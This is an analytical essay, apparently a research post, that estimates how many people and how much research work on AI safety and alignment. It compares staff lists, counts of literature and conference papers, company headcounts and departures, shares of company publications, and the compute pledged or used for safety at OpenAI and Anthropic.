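In an invented example, a list of staff at safety-branded organisations has 600 names, a list of people who have written alignment papers has 500, and 240 people are on both. The staff list contains 48% of the authors, so the estimate for the whole field is 600/0.48, or 1,250. The two lists together name 860 people, which leaves an estimated 390 on neither.

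The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. That assumption would fail badly here, because someone at a well-known safety organisation is likely to appear on its staff page, in a fellowship's records and on the Alignment Forum, while a professor in Beijing may appear on none of them. The next table shows an invented field of 3,000 people that would produce the same lists.

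| | At safety-branded organisations | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| On the staff list | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| On the author list | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| On both lists | 240 | 0 | 240 |

The formula still gives 1,250, less than half the true number, because the people outside safety-branded organisations had no chance of being on the staff list and only a 5% chance of being on the author list.

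Disagreement about what counts as alignment research can also make the estimate too high. If the 100 authors who work elsewhere don't do alignment research, they should come off the author list, and the estimate would fall to 600 × 400/240, or 1,000. The same two lists could therefore come from a field of 1,000 or 3,000 people, depending on whether those 100 authors count and how many others like them the lists missed.

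Using fellowship alumni records as the second list would also inflate the estimate, because alumni who have left the field can't appear on a current staff list, which shrinks the overlap. A third list would help a statistician estimate how strongly the lists are related, but it wouldn't account for people who have no chance of appearing on any of them.

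## Counts of published papers

Paper counts cover anyone who publishes, whether or not their employer calls itself an AI safety organisation, so they should include many of the academics that staff lists and fellowship records miss. They also give a figure for every year, which no headcount does. Some researchers have searched the whole scientific literature, and others have gone through every paper at a few large conferences. Their totals range from about 2,000 to about 56,000 papers because their definitions and sources differ. All the counts cover AI safety research as a whole, not just alignment research.

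### Searches of the whole literature

The simplest method is a keyword search. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases for topics such as value alignment, interpretability and AI ethics, and adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They found a marked rise in publications from 2015. But they had to leave out some topics, such as verification, because no search phrase gave a high enough share of relevant results. Even "alignment" can return irrelevant papers, since in computer vision it can mean lining up two images.

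Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022) relied less on wording. It used a map from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where both worked, that grouped the scientific literature into clusters of papers that cite one another. They used keywords to find 42 promising clusters, then read titles and abstracts and kept eight, which covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system its goal through human behaviour or feedback). These eight contained 15,197 papers, compared with over 1.9 million in all AI clusters, so they concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research. A cluster can include relevant papers that use unexpected words, but it also includes irrelevant ones, and they estimated that 62% to 96% of the papers in each cluster were relevant. Clusters are also a poor basis for a time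 series because they can change. The centre updated its map while the study was in preparation, and by publication the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form.

ETO, part of the same centre, used the classifier described in the first section, which judges each article separately. ETO's written definition of AI safety covers research that aims to make deployed AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects. Staff refined this definition over several rounds of labelling. ETO ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its Merged Academic Corpus. The corpus has more than 280 million scholarly articles in all fields, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

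ETO wrote rules to label its training articles, using keywords and other clues, including the year of publication. The year may be a reasonable clue for sorting a single article, but it is a problem in a time series, because a rule that makes recent articles more likely to get the safety label builds some growth into the labels. It is hard to tell how much of this growth reached the final counts, since the classifier learned from many rules at once.

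ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimates that about 30,000 AI safety articles came out between 2017 and 2022, that output grew 315% over the period, and that safety made up 2% of all AI research. Its companion post, *The state of global AI research*, estimates that there were about 1.2 million AI articles and that output grew 121%. Using the same data, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021.

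The 2% is an average over six years, during which the safety share rose. Safety output in 2022 was 4.15 times its 2017 level, and AI output was 2.21 times its 2017 level, so the safety share grew by a factor of 4.15/2.21, or almost 1.9. If both grew smoothly and the average was exactly 2%, the share rose from about 1.3% in 2017 to about 2.5% in 2022.

A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* moved the period forward to 2018–2023. It counted about 45,000 safety articles, again about 2% of AI research. Output grew 312% over the period, with an especially big jump in 2023.

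The current data on ETO's *AI safety* page covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, though the total could be between 55,000 and 58,000 because the 21% is rounded.

The next table compares the three releases. The American counts for the first two are the stated percentages multiplied by the stated totals.

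| Period | Safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

ETO's figures show the American share halving in two years, which is very unlikely to have happened. The third period drops the articles from 2018 and adds those from 2024, so the American total could fall from the second period only if Americans published fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the current data shows American output growing 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO must have revised the underlying data between releases. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes changes to ETO's records of where authors work, which may explain much of the discrepancy. Trends in ETO's data are better measured within a single release.

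In the current release, the United States has the slowest growth of the ten leading countries. China's output grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, and India's grew 1,481%. These figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract. In its guide to the Research Almanac, ETO says that Chinese-language publication data has become difficult to obtain and advises particular care with figures for China. If a Chinese research group switched from publishing in Chinese to English, its papers would appear in the data as new safety research.

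ETO's count also extends well beyond alignment, because its definition of safety covers any AI system doing its job reliably, such as one in a car. The ten companies with the most safety articles include the engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. ETO also acknowledges that its classifier sometimes produces false positives. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the other AI articles, those mistakes would make up about half of a 2% share. The 56,000 is therefore a rough measure of research on whether AI systems work properly.

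### Papers at the main machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at a few annual conferences, which release complete lists of the papers they accept. The number of safety papers at these conferences can therefore be compared with an exact total. ETO has no exact total, because its number of AI articles is itself a classifier's estimate.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes results from the AI Safety Research Tracker, which covers three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers work on frontier models and misalignment. The other classes are reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers,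 or 4.2%, in the safety class. The annual number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, and the share from 0.3% to 8.3%.

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year. The three have had similar safety shares, so its absence probably makes little difference to the 8.3%, but the count of 999 is incomplete. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers, as it did in 2025, and 8.3% of them are on safety, the total for 2026 will be about 1,440.

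The 25-fold rise in the share is much less certain than the 8.3%, because the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the classifier missed another nine papers from that year, the rise would be only about 12-fold. It may well have missed some, since few researchers then described their work in terms of frontier models and misalignment. The post gives no error rate for the classifier, but its creators have published the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can look for mistakes.

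The Tracker also searched the full texts of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the overall totals also show a decline. About 600 of some 2,300 papers have a link, which leaves roughly 450 of 1,350 for the years before 2026, or a third. The 2026 share is about half that, although the post describes the decline as slight.

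The creators think the search missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. New safety organisations that aren't on their list could affect the figure more. The ranking of individual organisations depends on the method of counting. The training programme MATS comes first with 48 papers if each paper is assigned to the organisation that led the work, but Google DeepMind comes first with 107 if every author's affiliation counts.

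These results support the main objection to McAleese's staff count, that a lot of safety research happens outside safety-branded organisations. But they don't show that five times as many people work full-time on safety outside those organisations as inside them, because safety organisations publish much of their work elsewhere and many of the outside authors have written only one safety paper. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and identified 9,634 authors who had published on safety but not on AI ethics. Only 1,233 of them, or 13%, had more than one paper in the data. The rest probably include students starting a career in safety and people from other fields who joined a single project.

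### A second conference count

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) provides a second series. To study whether safety research deals with racial harm, Silva and Oduro identified the safety papers among 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that none of the safety papers named Black communities. The conferences were the Tracker's three, a fourth general AI conference (AAAI), three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on the ethics and social effects of AI (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO).

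Silva and Oduro classified the papers in two stages, using only titles and abstracts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first sorted the papers into four classes, with instructions to keep a paper as safety or ethics when in doubt, and put 3,172 in the safety class. A later version of the same model then scored how central safety was to each of those. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was only a minor topic, which left 2,182.

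| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Share of accepted papers | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The shares never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. In both series, the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Conferences accept papers some months after researchers do the work, so much of that increase probably reflects research from 2023, when ETO also found an especially big jump.

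The close agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many papers and similar methods. About 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 the two projects list the same number of papers from those conferences. Both projects also used models from the same DeepSeek family and nearly identical sets of classes. If those models tend to misclassify a certain type of abstract, both counts will contain the error.

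The second count also covers seven other conferences. If the two classifiers flagged the same number of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which are in both counts, then the share of safety papers at the other seven rose from about 0.2% in 2020 to about 7% in 2025. The rise is therefore probably not limited to the three shared conferences.

AI ethics had no comparable rise. Silva and Oduro define it as research on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Its share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, although the number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences expanded. Safety overtook it in 2025. The flat ethics share makes it unlikely that safety grew only because researchers were paying more attention to the harms of AI in general. Counting safety and ethics as one field also makes growth look much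 smaller. Safety's share rose about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the combined share rose about 2.4-fold, from 5.1% to 12.4%.

### How reliable the conference counts are

Silva and Oduro tested their labels more thoroughly than the Tracker's creators did. They had a model from another family, Gemma 4, repeat the first stage on 400 papers. After weighting the sample to match the whole collection, they found that the two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper. One of the authors then judged the 30 disagreements and sided with Gemma in 18. In all 18, the study had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, as expected given the instruction to keep doubtful papers. This check can't detect cases where both models made the same mistake.

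The models agreed less about which papers to drop in the second stage. They gave the same answer for 85% of papers, but since most papers pass this stage, much of that agreement could arise by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The author sided with the study's own labels in 29 of 34 disagreements, so the labels may be better than the kappa suggests.

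Silva and Oduro report that the second stage lowers the share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year, and conclude that the upward trend isn't an artefact of the first stage. They are right about the direction, but the size of the rise depends heavily on which series one uses. With a constant gap of 1.5 points, the first-stage share would have risen fourfold, from about 2% in 2020 to about 8% in 2025, compared with 13-fold for the final series. The difference comes almost entirely from 2020, when removing 1.5 points took away three-quarters of the papers the first stage had kept. The final series is probably closer to the truth, since the first stage kept doubtful cases on purpose, but it would be unwise to put much weight on the 13-fold figure.

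The definition of safety research can also create apparent growth. Silva and Oduro count research on attacks against language models as safety, but classify the same kind of research on narrow image-recognition models as reliability, so that ordinary improvements in reliability don't count as safety. As a result, someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and attacks on chatbots in 2024 enters the safety count in 2024 without having changed subject much. Part of the rise in safety papers must reflect the whole field's move to language models, but nobody has measured how much.

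Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition and got quite different results. They filtered 102,329 papers with 216 keywords and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety and another 609 combined safety with ethics, together 3.4% of the original collection. Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels for papers that appear in both studies. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage put only 27% in the safety class. It put 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning, and most of the rest under ethics. Agreement was much higher for the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics, at 81%.

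None of these classifiers accounts for why the researchers did the work. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier hand-compiled collection, did take motive into account. In discussing some borderline papers, one of its compilers was inclined to leave them out because the work would probably have happened even if nobody were worried about transformative AI. This test is better for measuring how much extra research that worry has produced, but it is difficult to apply to 50,000 abstracts, few of which explain the researchers' motives.

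### Research that the counts miss

Conference counts leave out most preprints, the papers that researchers post online before or instead of formal publication. The Tracker's creators consider this an important limitation, and they present their results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research rather than a study of the whole safety field. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because nobody has reviewed them and because many later become conference papers, so including both would count the same work twice.

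*The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to search new preprints for safety research, reported in its weekly digests that it reviewed 978 papers in one week of March 2026 and 856 in the next. Many of these papers may have nothing to do with safety, so the figures can't be added to the conference counts.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives a better indication. Its author started with about 350 safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out and summarise the relevant ones. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers. Even if it includes all 2,182 of Silva and Oduro's papers, about 1,800 others are missing from their count. Some of those date from 2026, which Silva and Oduro did not cover, and the rest appeared outside the ten conferences or fell outside their definition.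 The author notes that the database is skewed towards papers close to the original 350, and suspects that it is missing many from 2020 and 2021, so it would be a poor guide to growth.

Both counts leave out some work from the conferences they cover. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, where researchers often present early results, and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A new test for dangerous abilities might well appear in a benchmark track, so their count probably understates work on evaluations. The Tracker also covers only main-conference papers. Neither count includes rejected papers, and the three conferences in the Tracker accept 20% to 30% of submissions. If reviewers became more willing to accept safety papers over the period, the number accepted would have grown faster than the amount of research.

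Alignment researchers also publish a good deal outside academic outlets. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or in blog posts and the comments under them. This is still partly true, and readers of the Claude database soon pointed out that it lacked forum posts and some of the research that Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website. A paper count may therefore be most incomplete for the organisations that the staff counts cover best. It can also rise without any increase in research, for example when a group that used to write forum posts starts submitting the same work to ICLR.

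Counts of published papers miss unpublished research. ETO warns that it cannot know how much commercial and military research stays private. Juric and colleagues gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. Semafor observed in 2024 that large technology companies had been releasing fewer research papers since ChatGPT arrived. If that applies to their safety research too, the counts understate recent growth. The missing work could also be among the most relevant, since only a company's staff can freely study its unreleased models.

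Finally, a count gives a year's work by ten people the same weight as a student's three-month project. The creator of the Claude database, a former quantitative trader new to the field, came to think that most of the papers were not substantive, and that most of their authors were trying to build academic reputations rather than prevent a catastrophe. This is one person's impression, but paper counts do overstate the growth in effort if the average paper comes to involve less work. If the work behind the average safety paper halved between 2023 and 2025, the Tracker's sevenfold rise in papers would mean a less than fourfold rise in effort.

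Another method is to weight papers by their citations. ETO found that safety articles from 2018–2023 had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Weighting by citations would therefore raise safety's share of AI research from 2% to about 3.5%. But citations measure attention, which depends on how many other people are writing about the same subject, and older papers have had longer to collect them. They are no better than a simple count at showing how much work went into a paper. The Tracker's creators considered having a language model score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but decided against it because the model's judgements were poor.

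## Safety staff and published research at AI companies

Paper counts miss the work that companies keep private. Several readers of McAleese's staff counts thought the figures for companies were too low. The broadest estimate of safety staff comes from a journalist, not from the companies, which know how many people they employ on safety.

### Olson's estimate for four companies

Olson (2026) suggested in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that everyone who focuses on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count doesn't cover Meta.

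Olson calls the estimate rough and, according to Mentat, didn't disclose the counting method or define a safety job. The 3.4% also averages very different companies. Mentat gives two or three safety staff for xAI and about 200 for OpenAI. If both figures are part of the 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about the column, puts OpenAI's total staff at about 4,500. Safety staff would then be about 4.4% of OpenAI's employees and about 2.7% of the other three companies' combined staff.

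Estimates of the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety depend heavily on the date of the staff total. englundmacro's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026) takes that figure from a column Olson wrote in February, while Intelligibberish gave about 1,500 a month later. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public provided better figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports them as roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Staff therefore grew by about 170% a year, or 64% every six months. At that pace, dividing a safety count by a staff total from six months later makes the share look almost 40% lower than it was.

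The share of Anthropic's employees who work on safety has very probably fallen since the company's early years, though their number has probably risen. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023. McAleese guessed in 2022 that it had 15 safety researchers, which would have been about 18% of those 85. To keep that share, Anthropic would have needed about 930 safety staff by September 2026, two and a half times Olson's figure for all four companies. Even starting from McAleese's lower bound of five, it would have needed about 310.

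Safety staff make up a smaller share of all staff when a company hires salespeople, even if the balance between safety and other research stays the same. Headcounts also leave out spending on compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on these in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.2 billion on personnel.

The companies' public commitments and safety grades don't show how many safety staff they employ. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI. That duty doesn't require any particular number of safety staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies.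 Mentat notes that the four companies scored poorly on existential safety. A poor grade could result from too few staff, weak plans or problems that nobody knows how to solve, so it can't be used to estimate the number of staff.

### Narrow and broad counts at OpenAI

Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff differ by a factor of 13. McAleese's list from September 2025 gives 15 FTEs, and Mentat's summary from six months later gives about 200. These are 0.3% and 4.4% of 4,500 employees. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in six months, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in who counts as safety staff and from errors in the guesses.

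Mentat points out that "safety" can cover alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy. Trust-and-safety staff mostly deal with misuse of the product, so their number tends to rise with the number of customers. If OpenAI doubled that team, a broad count of safety staff would show rapid growth even if the company had hired no alignment researchers.

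People outside safety teams also do some safety work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes company research teams as becoming tightly integrated with product teams. If 500 engineers at a company each spent 5% of their time on making a model refuse dangerous requests, they would do 25 FTEs of safety work, more than McAleese's figure for OpenAI. They would add nothing to a count of full-time safety staff but 500 to a count of everyone who does some safety work.

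McAleese's definition is closer to alignment research than Olson's, but the figure of 15 may well be too low. Olson's definition is unknown, but 200 would be surprisingly high if it covered only alignment researchers. OpenAI probably has between 15 and 200 alignment researchers, and the public evidence doesn't narrow that range much further.

### Departures and reorganisations

Companies rarely announce the size of their safety teams, but the press often reports when people leave them. The best-known departures in 2024 were at OpenAI. Its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, lasted less than a year. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that spring, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the resources the company had promised. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cited a former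 researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) had left by August.

In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team after 16 months and moved its members to other jobs in the company, according to Intelligibberish. The same month, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described one executive taking charge of both sets of teams.

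In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted in an update that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. An Anthropic resignation was in the news by September, and *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) described researchers who thought safety was falling behind as companies raced to build more capable systems.

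These departures don't establish that the safety teams are shrinking, because a team's size also depends on hiring. A team of 100 that loses 40 people and hires 60 has grown by 20%, even though 40% of its original members have left. The figure of nearly half in 2024 has the same limitation, because it covers only departures and leaves out anyone OpenAI hired as a replacement.

New hires get less attention than departures unless they are senior. valter-silva-au's *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026) summarises one senior hire from February. If the new recruit worked on safety at Anthropic, the move added one person to OpenAI's safety staff and took one from Anthropic's, leaving the size of the field unchanged. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Adding up departures across companies would count both moves as losses to the field.

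Reorganisations can change a count without anyone leaving. When OpenAI reassigned the seven members of Mission Alignment, it lost seven safety staff if they stopped working on safety, but none if they took the same work to other teams. Seven people would be 3.5% of a safety staff of 200, but almost half of McAleese's figure of 15. It is also doubtful whether the team belonged in a count of alignment researchers, since its job was the much broader one of ensuring that OpenAI's work benefited humanity.

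The July merger creates a similar problem for anyone repeating these counts. Putting safety and research under one executive could give safety researchers more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, or it could take away their independence. Either way, outsiders will find it harder to tell who belongs to the safety staff, and a lower count next year might reflect only the new structure.

Departures also become more frequent as teams grow. If a fifth of safety staff leave every year, a team of 50 loses 10 people and a team of 200 loses 40. Safety teams could therefore be much larger than in 2024 despite a run of resignations in 2026. The resignations are better evidence of how some senior staff view their employers' priorities than of how many people work on safety.

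Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. Starting from 200 safety staff and 4,500 employees, OpenAI would need about 155 more safety staff to keep safety staff's share of employees at 4.4%. If it added none, the share would fall to 2.5%. The plan prioritized product development, engineering, research and sales. It didn't list safety, though some of the new researchers may well work on it.

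### The safety share of company publications

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Gemini language model to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve of joined straight lines to each company's results to estimate how its safety share had changed.

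The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke most. Finke called it "very robust" and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from the 2023 era. Finke also allowed that Anthropic may do as much safety research as before but now say more in public about products such as its coding tool Claude Code.

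The trends are uncertain because the yearly samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If its true safety share were 50%, chance alone would often move a single year's figure by 20 percentage points in either direction. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, the margin would be 34 points, and for Google DeepMind about 9. The fitted curves reduce this noise by combining several years, but Finke noted that the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies still overlap or almost overlap. The rounding could also distort the shares. If ten titles each had a 40% chance of being about safety, about four would probably be about safety, but the method would count none.

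Most objections to Finke's analysis concerned which publications it covered. One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program hadn't searched. Finke accepted this and planned a second version. The omission could easily change the result for Anthropic. If the main site had 20 posts in a year, 8 of them on safety, the share would be 40%, and adding 20 safety posts from the alignment site would raise it to 70%. If Anthropic gradually moved its safety posts from the main site to the alignment site, the share on the main site would fall even if the research hadn't changed. Until someone repeats the analysis with both sites, the decline is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities.

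Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini language models, which lowers safety's share of its papers. The reader who raised this thought public data couldn't answer the question at all, because the relevant measure is safety's share of the work on frontier language models, and companies publish little of that work. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months. The reader replied that frontier labs very rarely share research that would improve the capabilities of their best models, while many still publish safety research.

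This difference in openness can make safety almost any share of a company's published research. The next table shows an invented company that does 50 safety projects and 950 capabilities projects a year. It always publishes half of its safety research, but the share of its capabilities research that it publishes falls from 20% to 4%.

| | Projects | Published at first | Published later |
|---|---|---|---|
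| Safety | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Capabilities | 950 | 190 | 38 |
| Safety share | 5% | 12% | 40% |

Safety's share of published research more than triples, although the research itself stays the same. OpenAI's rising share could have a similar cause, since competition gives companies a reason to keep capabilities research secret. The need for permission to publish may affect safety papers too. Finke knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who report more difficulty than others in getting it.

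A larger dataset by Strauss and colleagues covers more companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also includes six American universities for comparison. It builds on a 2024 dataset by Delaney and colleagues, which covered company research on technical safety, but only work on models before deployment. Strauss and colleagues widened the definition to include policy research and work on the safety and reliability of products already in use. They searched a database of academic papers for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, and used OpenAI's o3-mini model to classify the results.

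The study found 383 safety and reliability papers from the companies and 795 from the universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It lists the two groups' total generative AI output as 2,157 and 6,104 papers, which would make the safety shares 18% and 13%. But its stated total of 9,439 papers is the sum of all four numbers, so the two larger figures may leave out the safety papers. In that case, the shares are 15% and 12%. The companies have the higher share either way.

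The search terms exclude much of Google DeepMind's unrelated scientific work, which partly answers the objection to Finke's figures. Strauss and colleagues also include Meta, but they probably undercount its research because they didn't collect papers from its website. They divide credit for each paper by its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, all the generative AI research in the dataset comes to only 64 papers for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic, although both companies have thousands of employees. A safety trend for either company would again depend on a handful of papers.

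In the same data, Strauss and colleagues found that the safety research companies publish increasingly concentrates on model alignment and on testing and evaluation, while work on problems such as bias in deployed models has declined. So a company's alignment output can grow faster than its safety output as a whole. However, their alignment category includes RLHF and similar training, so growth in that category may not mean that research on keeping very capable systems under control has grown.

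Safety accounts for 15% to 18% of the companies' papers but, by Olson's estimate, only 3.4% of their staff. The two figures cover different companies and years and use different definitions, but taken at face value they would mean that safety staff publish five or six times as many papers per person as other staff. That is quite plausible, because the other staff include salespeople, who don't write papers, and researchers who aren't allowed to publish theirs.

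## The safety share of company computing power

The share of a company's computing power that goes to safety doesn't depend on who counts as a safety researcher, as staff counts do, or on what the company chooses to release, as publication counts do. Someone still has to decide which work is safety work. Compute is expensive, and chips that safety researchers are using can't also train a better model or serve customers. Computing jobs leave records of who started them, when, and on how many chips, which an auditor could compare with the company's chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity use. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

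A company's total computing power is easier to establish than how it is divided. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 things to measure inside AI companies, including how compute is divided among research activities. They consider this division relatively straightforward for companies to track, but note that someone still has to build the systems that classify computing jobs.

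Safety's share of compute can differ a lot from its share of staff. If safety researchers are a fraction *s* of research staff, and each uses *r* times as much compute as the average colleague, then

$$\text{safety share of compute} = \frac{rs}{rs + 1 - s}$$

If safety researchers make up 10% of a company's staff and each uses half as much compute as other staff, safety gets 5.3% of the compute. If each uses twice as much, it gets 18%. A small team training a new frontier model can use much of a company's chips for weeks, while someone studying a small model's internals may need very few. A low compute share can therefore mean that safety researchers are short of chips or that they don't need many.

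### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its computing capacity has grown greatly since. People often shorten the pledge to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which would have been a much larger promise.

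Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives OpenAI's own figures for its computing capacity, measured by the electrical power its chips draw: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the capacity at the end of 2025. "Secured" may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even if it covered everything running at the end of 2024, a fifth would be only about 6% of the capacity at the end of 2025.

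The timing was also unclear. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI never gave the team a definite rule for calculating the 20%. The commitment could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

Unnamed sources told Fortune that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to 20%. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team with about three of the four years left, so it can't easily defend a first-year shortfall by saying it had planned to provide most of the compute later. OpenAI almost certainly didn't keep its pledge to the team, though it never published figures that would show the size of the shortfall.

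That summer OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. Dropping the 2023 baseline made the commitment larger, but counting anything the company calls safety, rather than one team's research, made it much easier to meet. For example, running misuse filters on products could account for much of the 20%.

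### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. The publication covers AI's role in AI research, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Outsiders could previously only guess at this figure, which appears in the publication's compute section.

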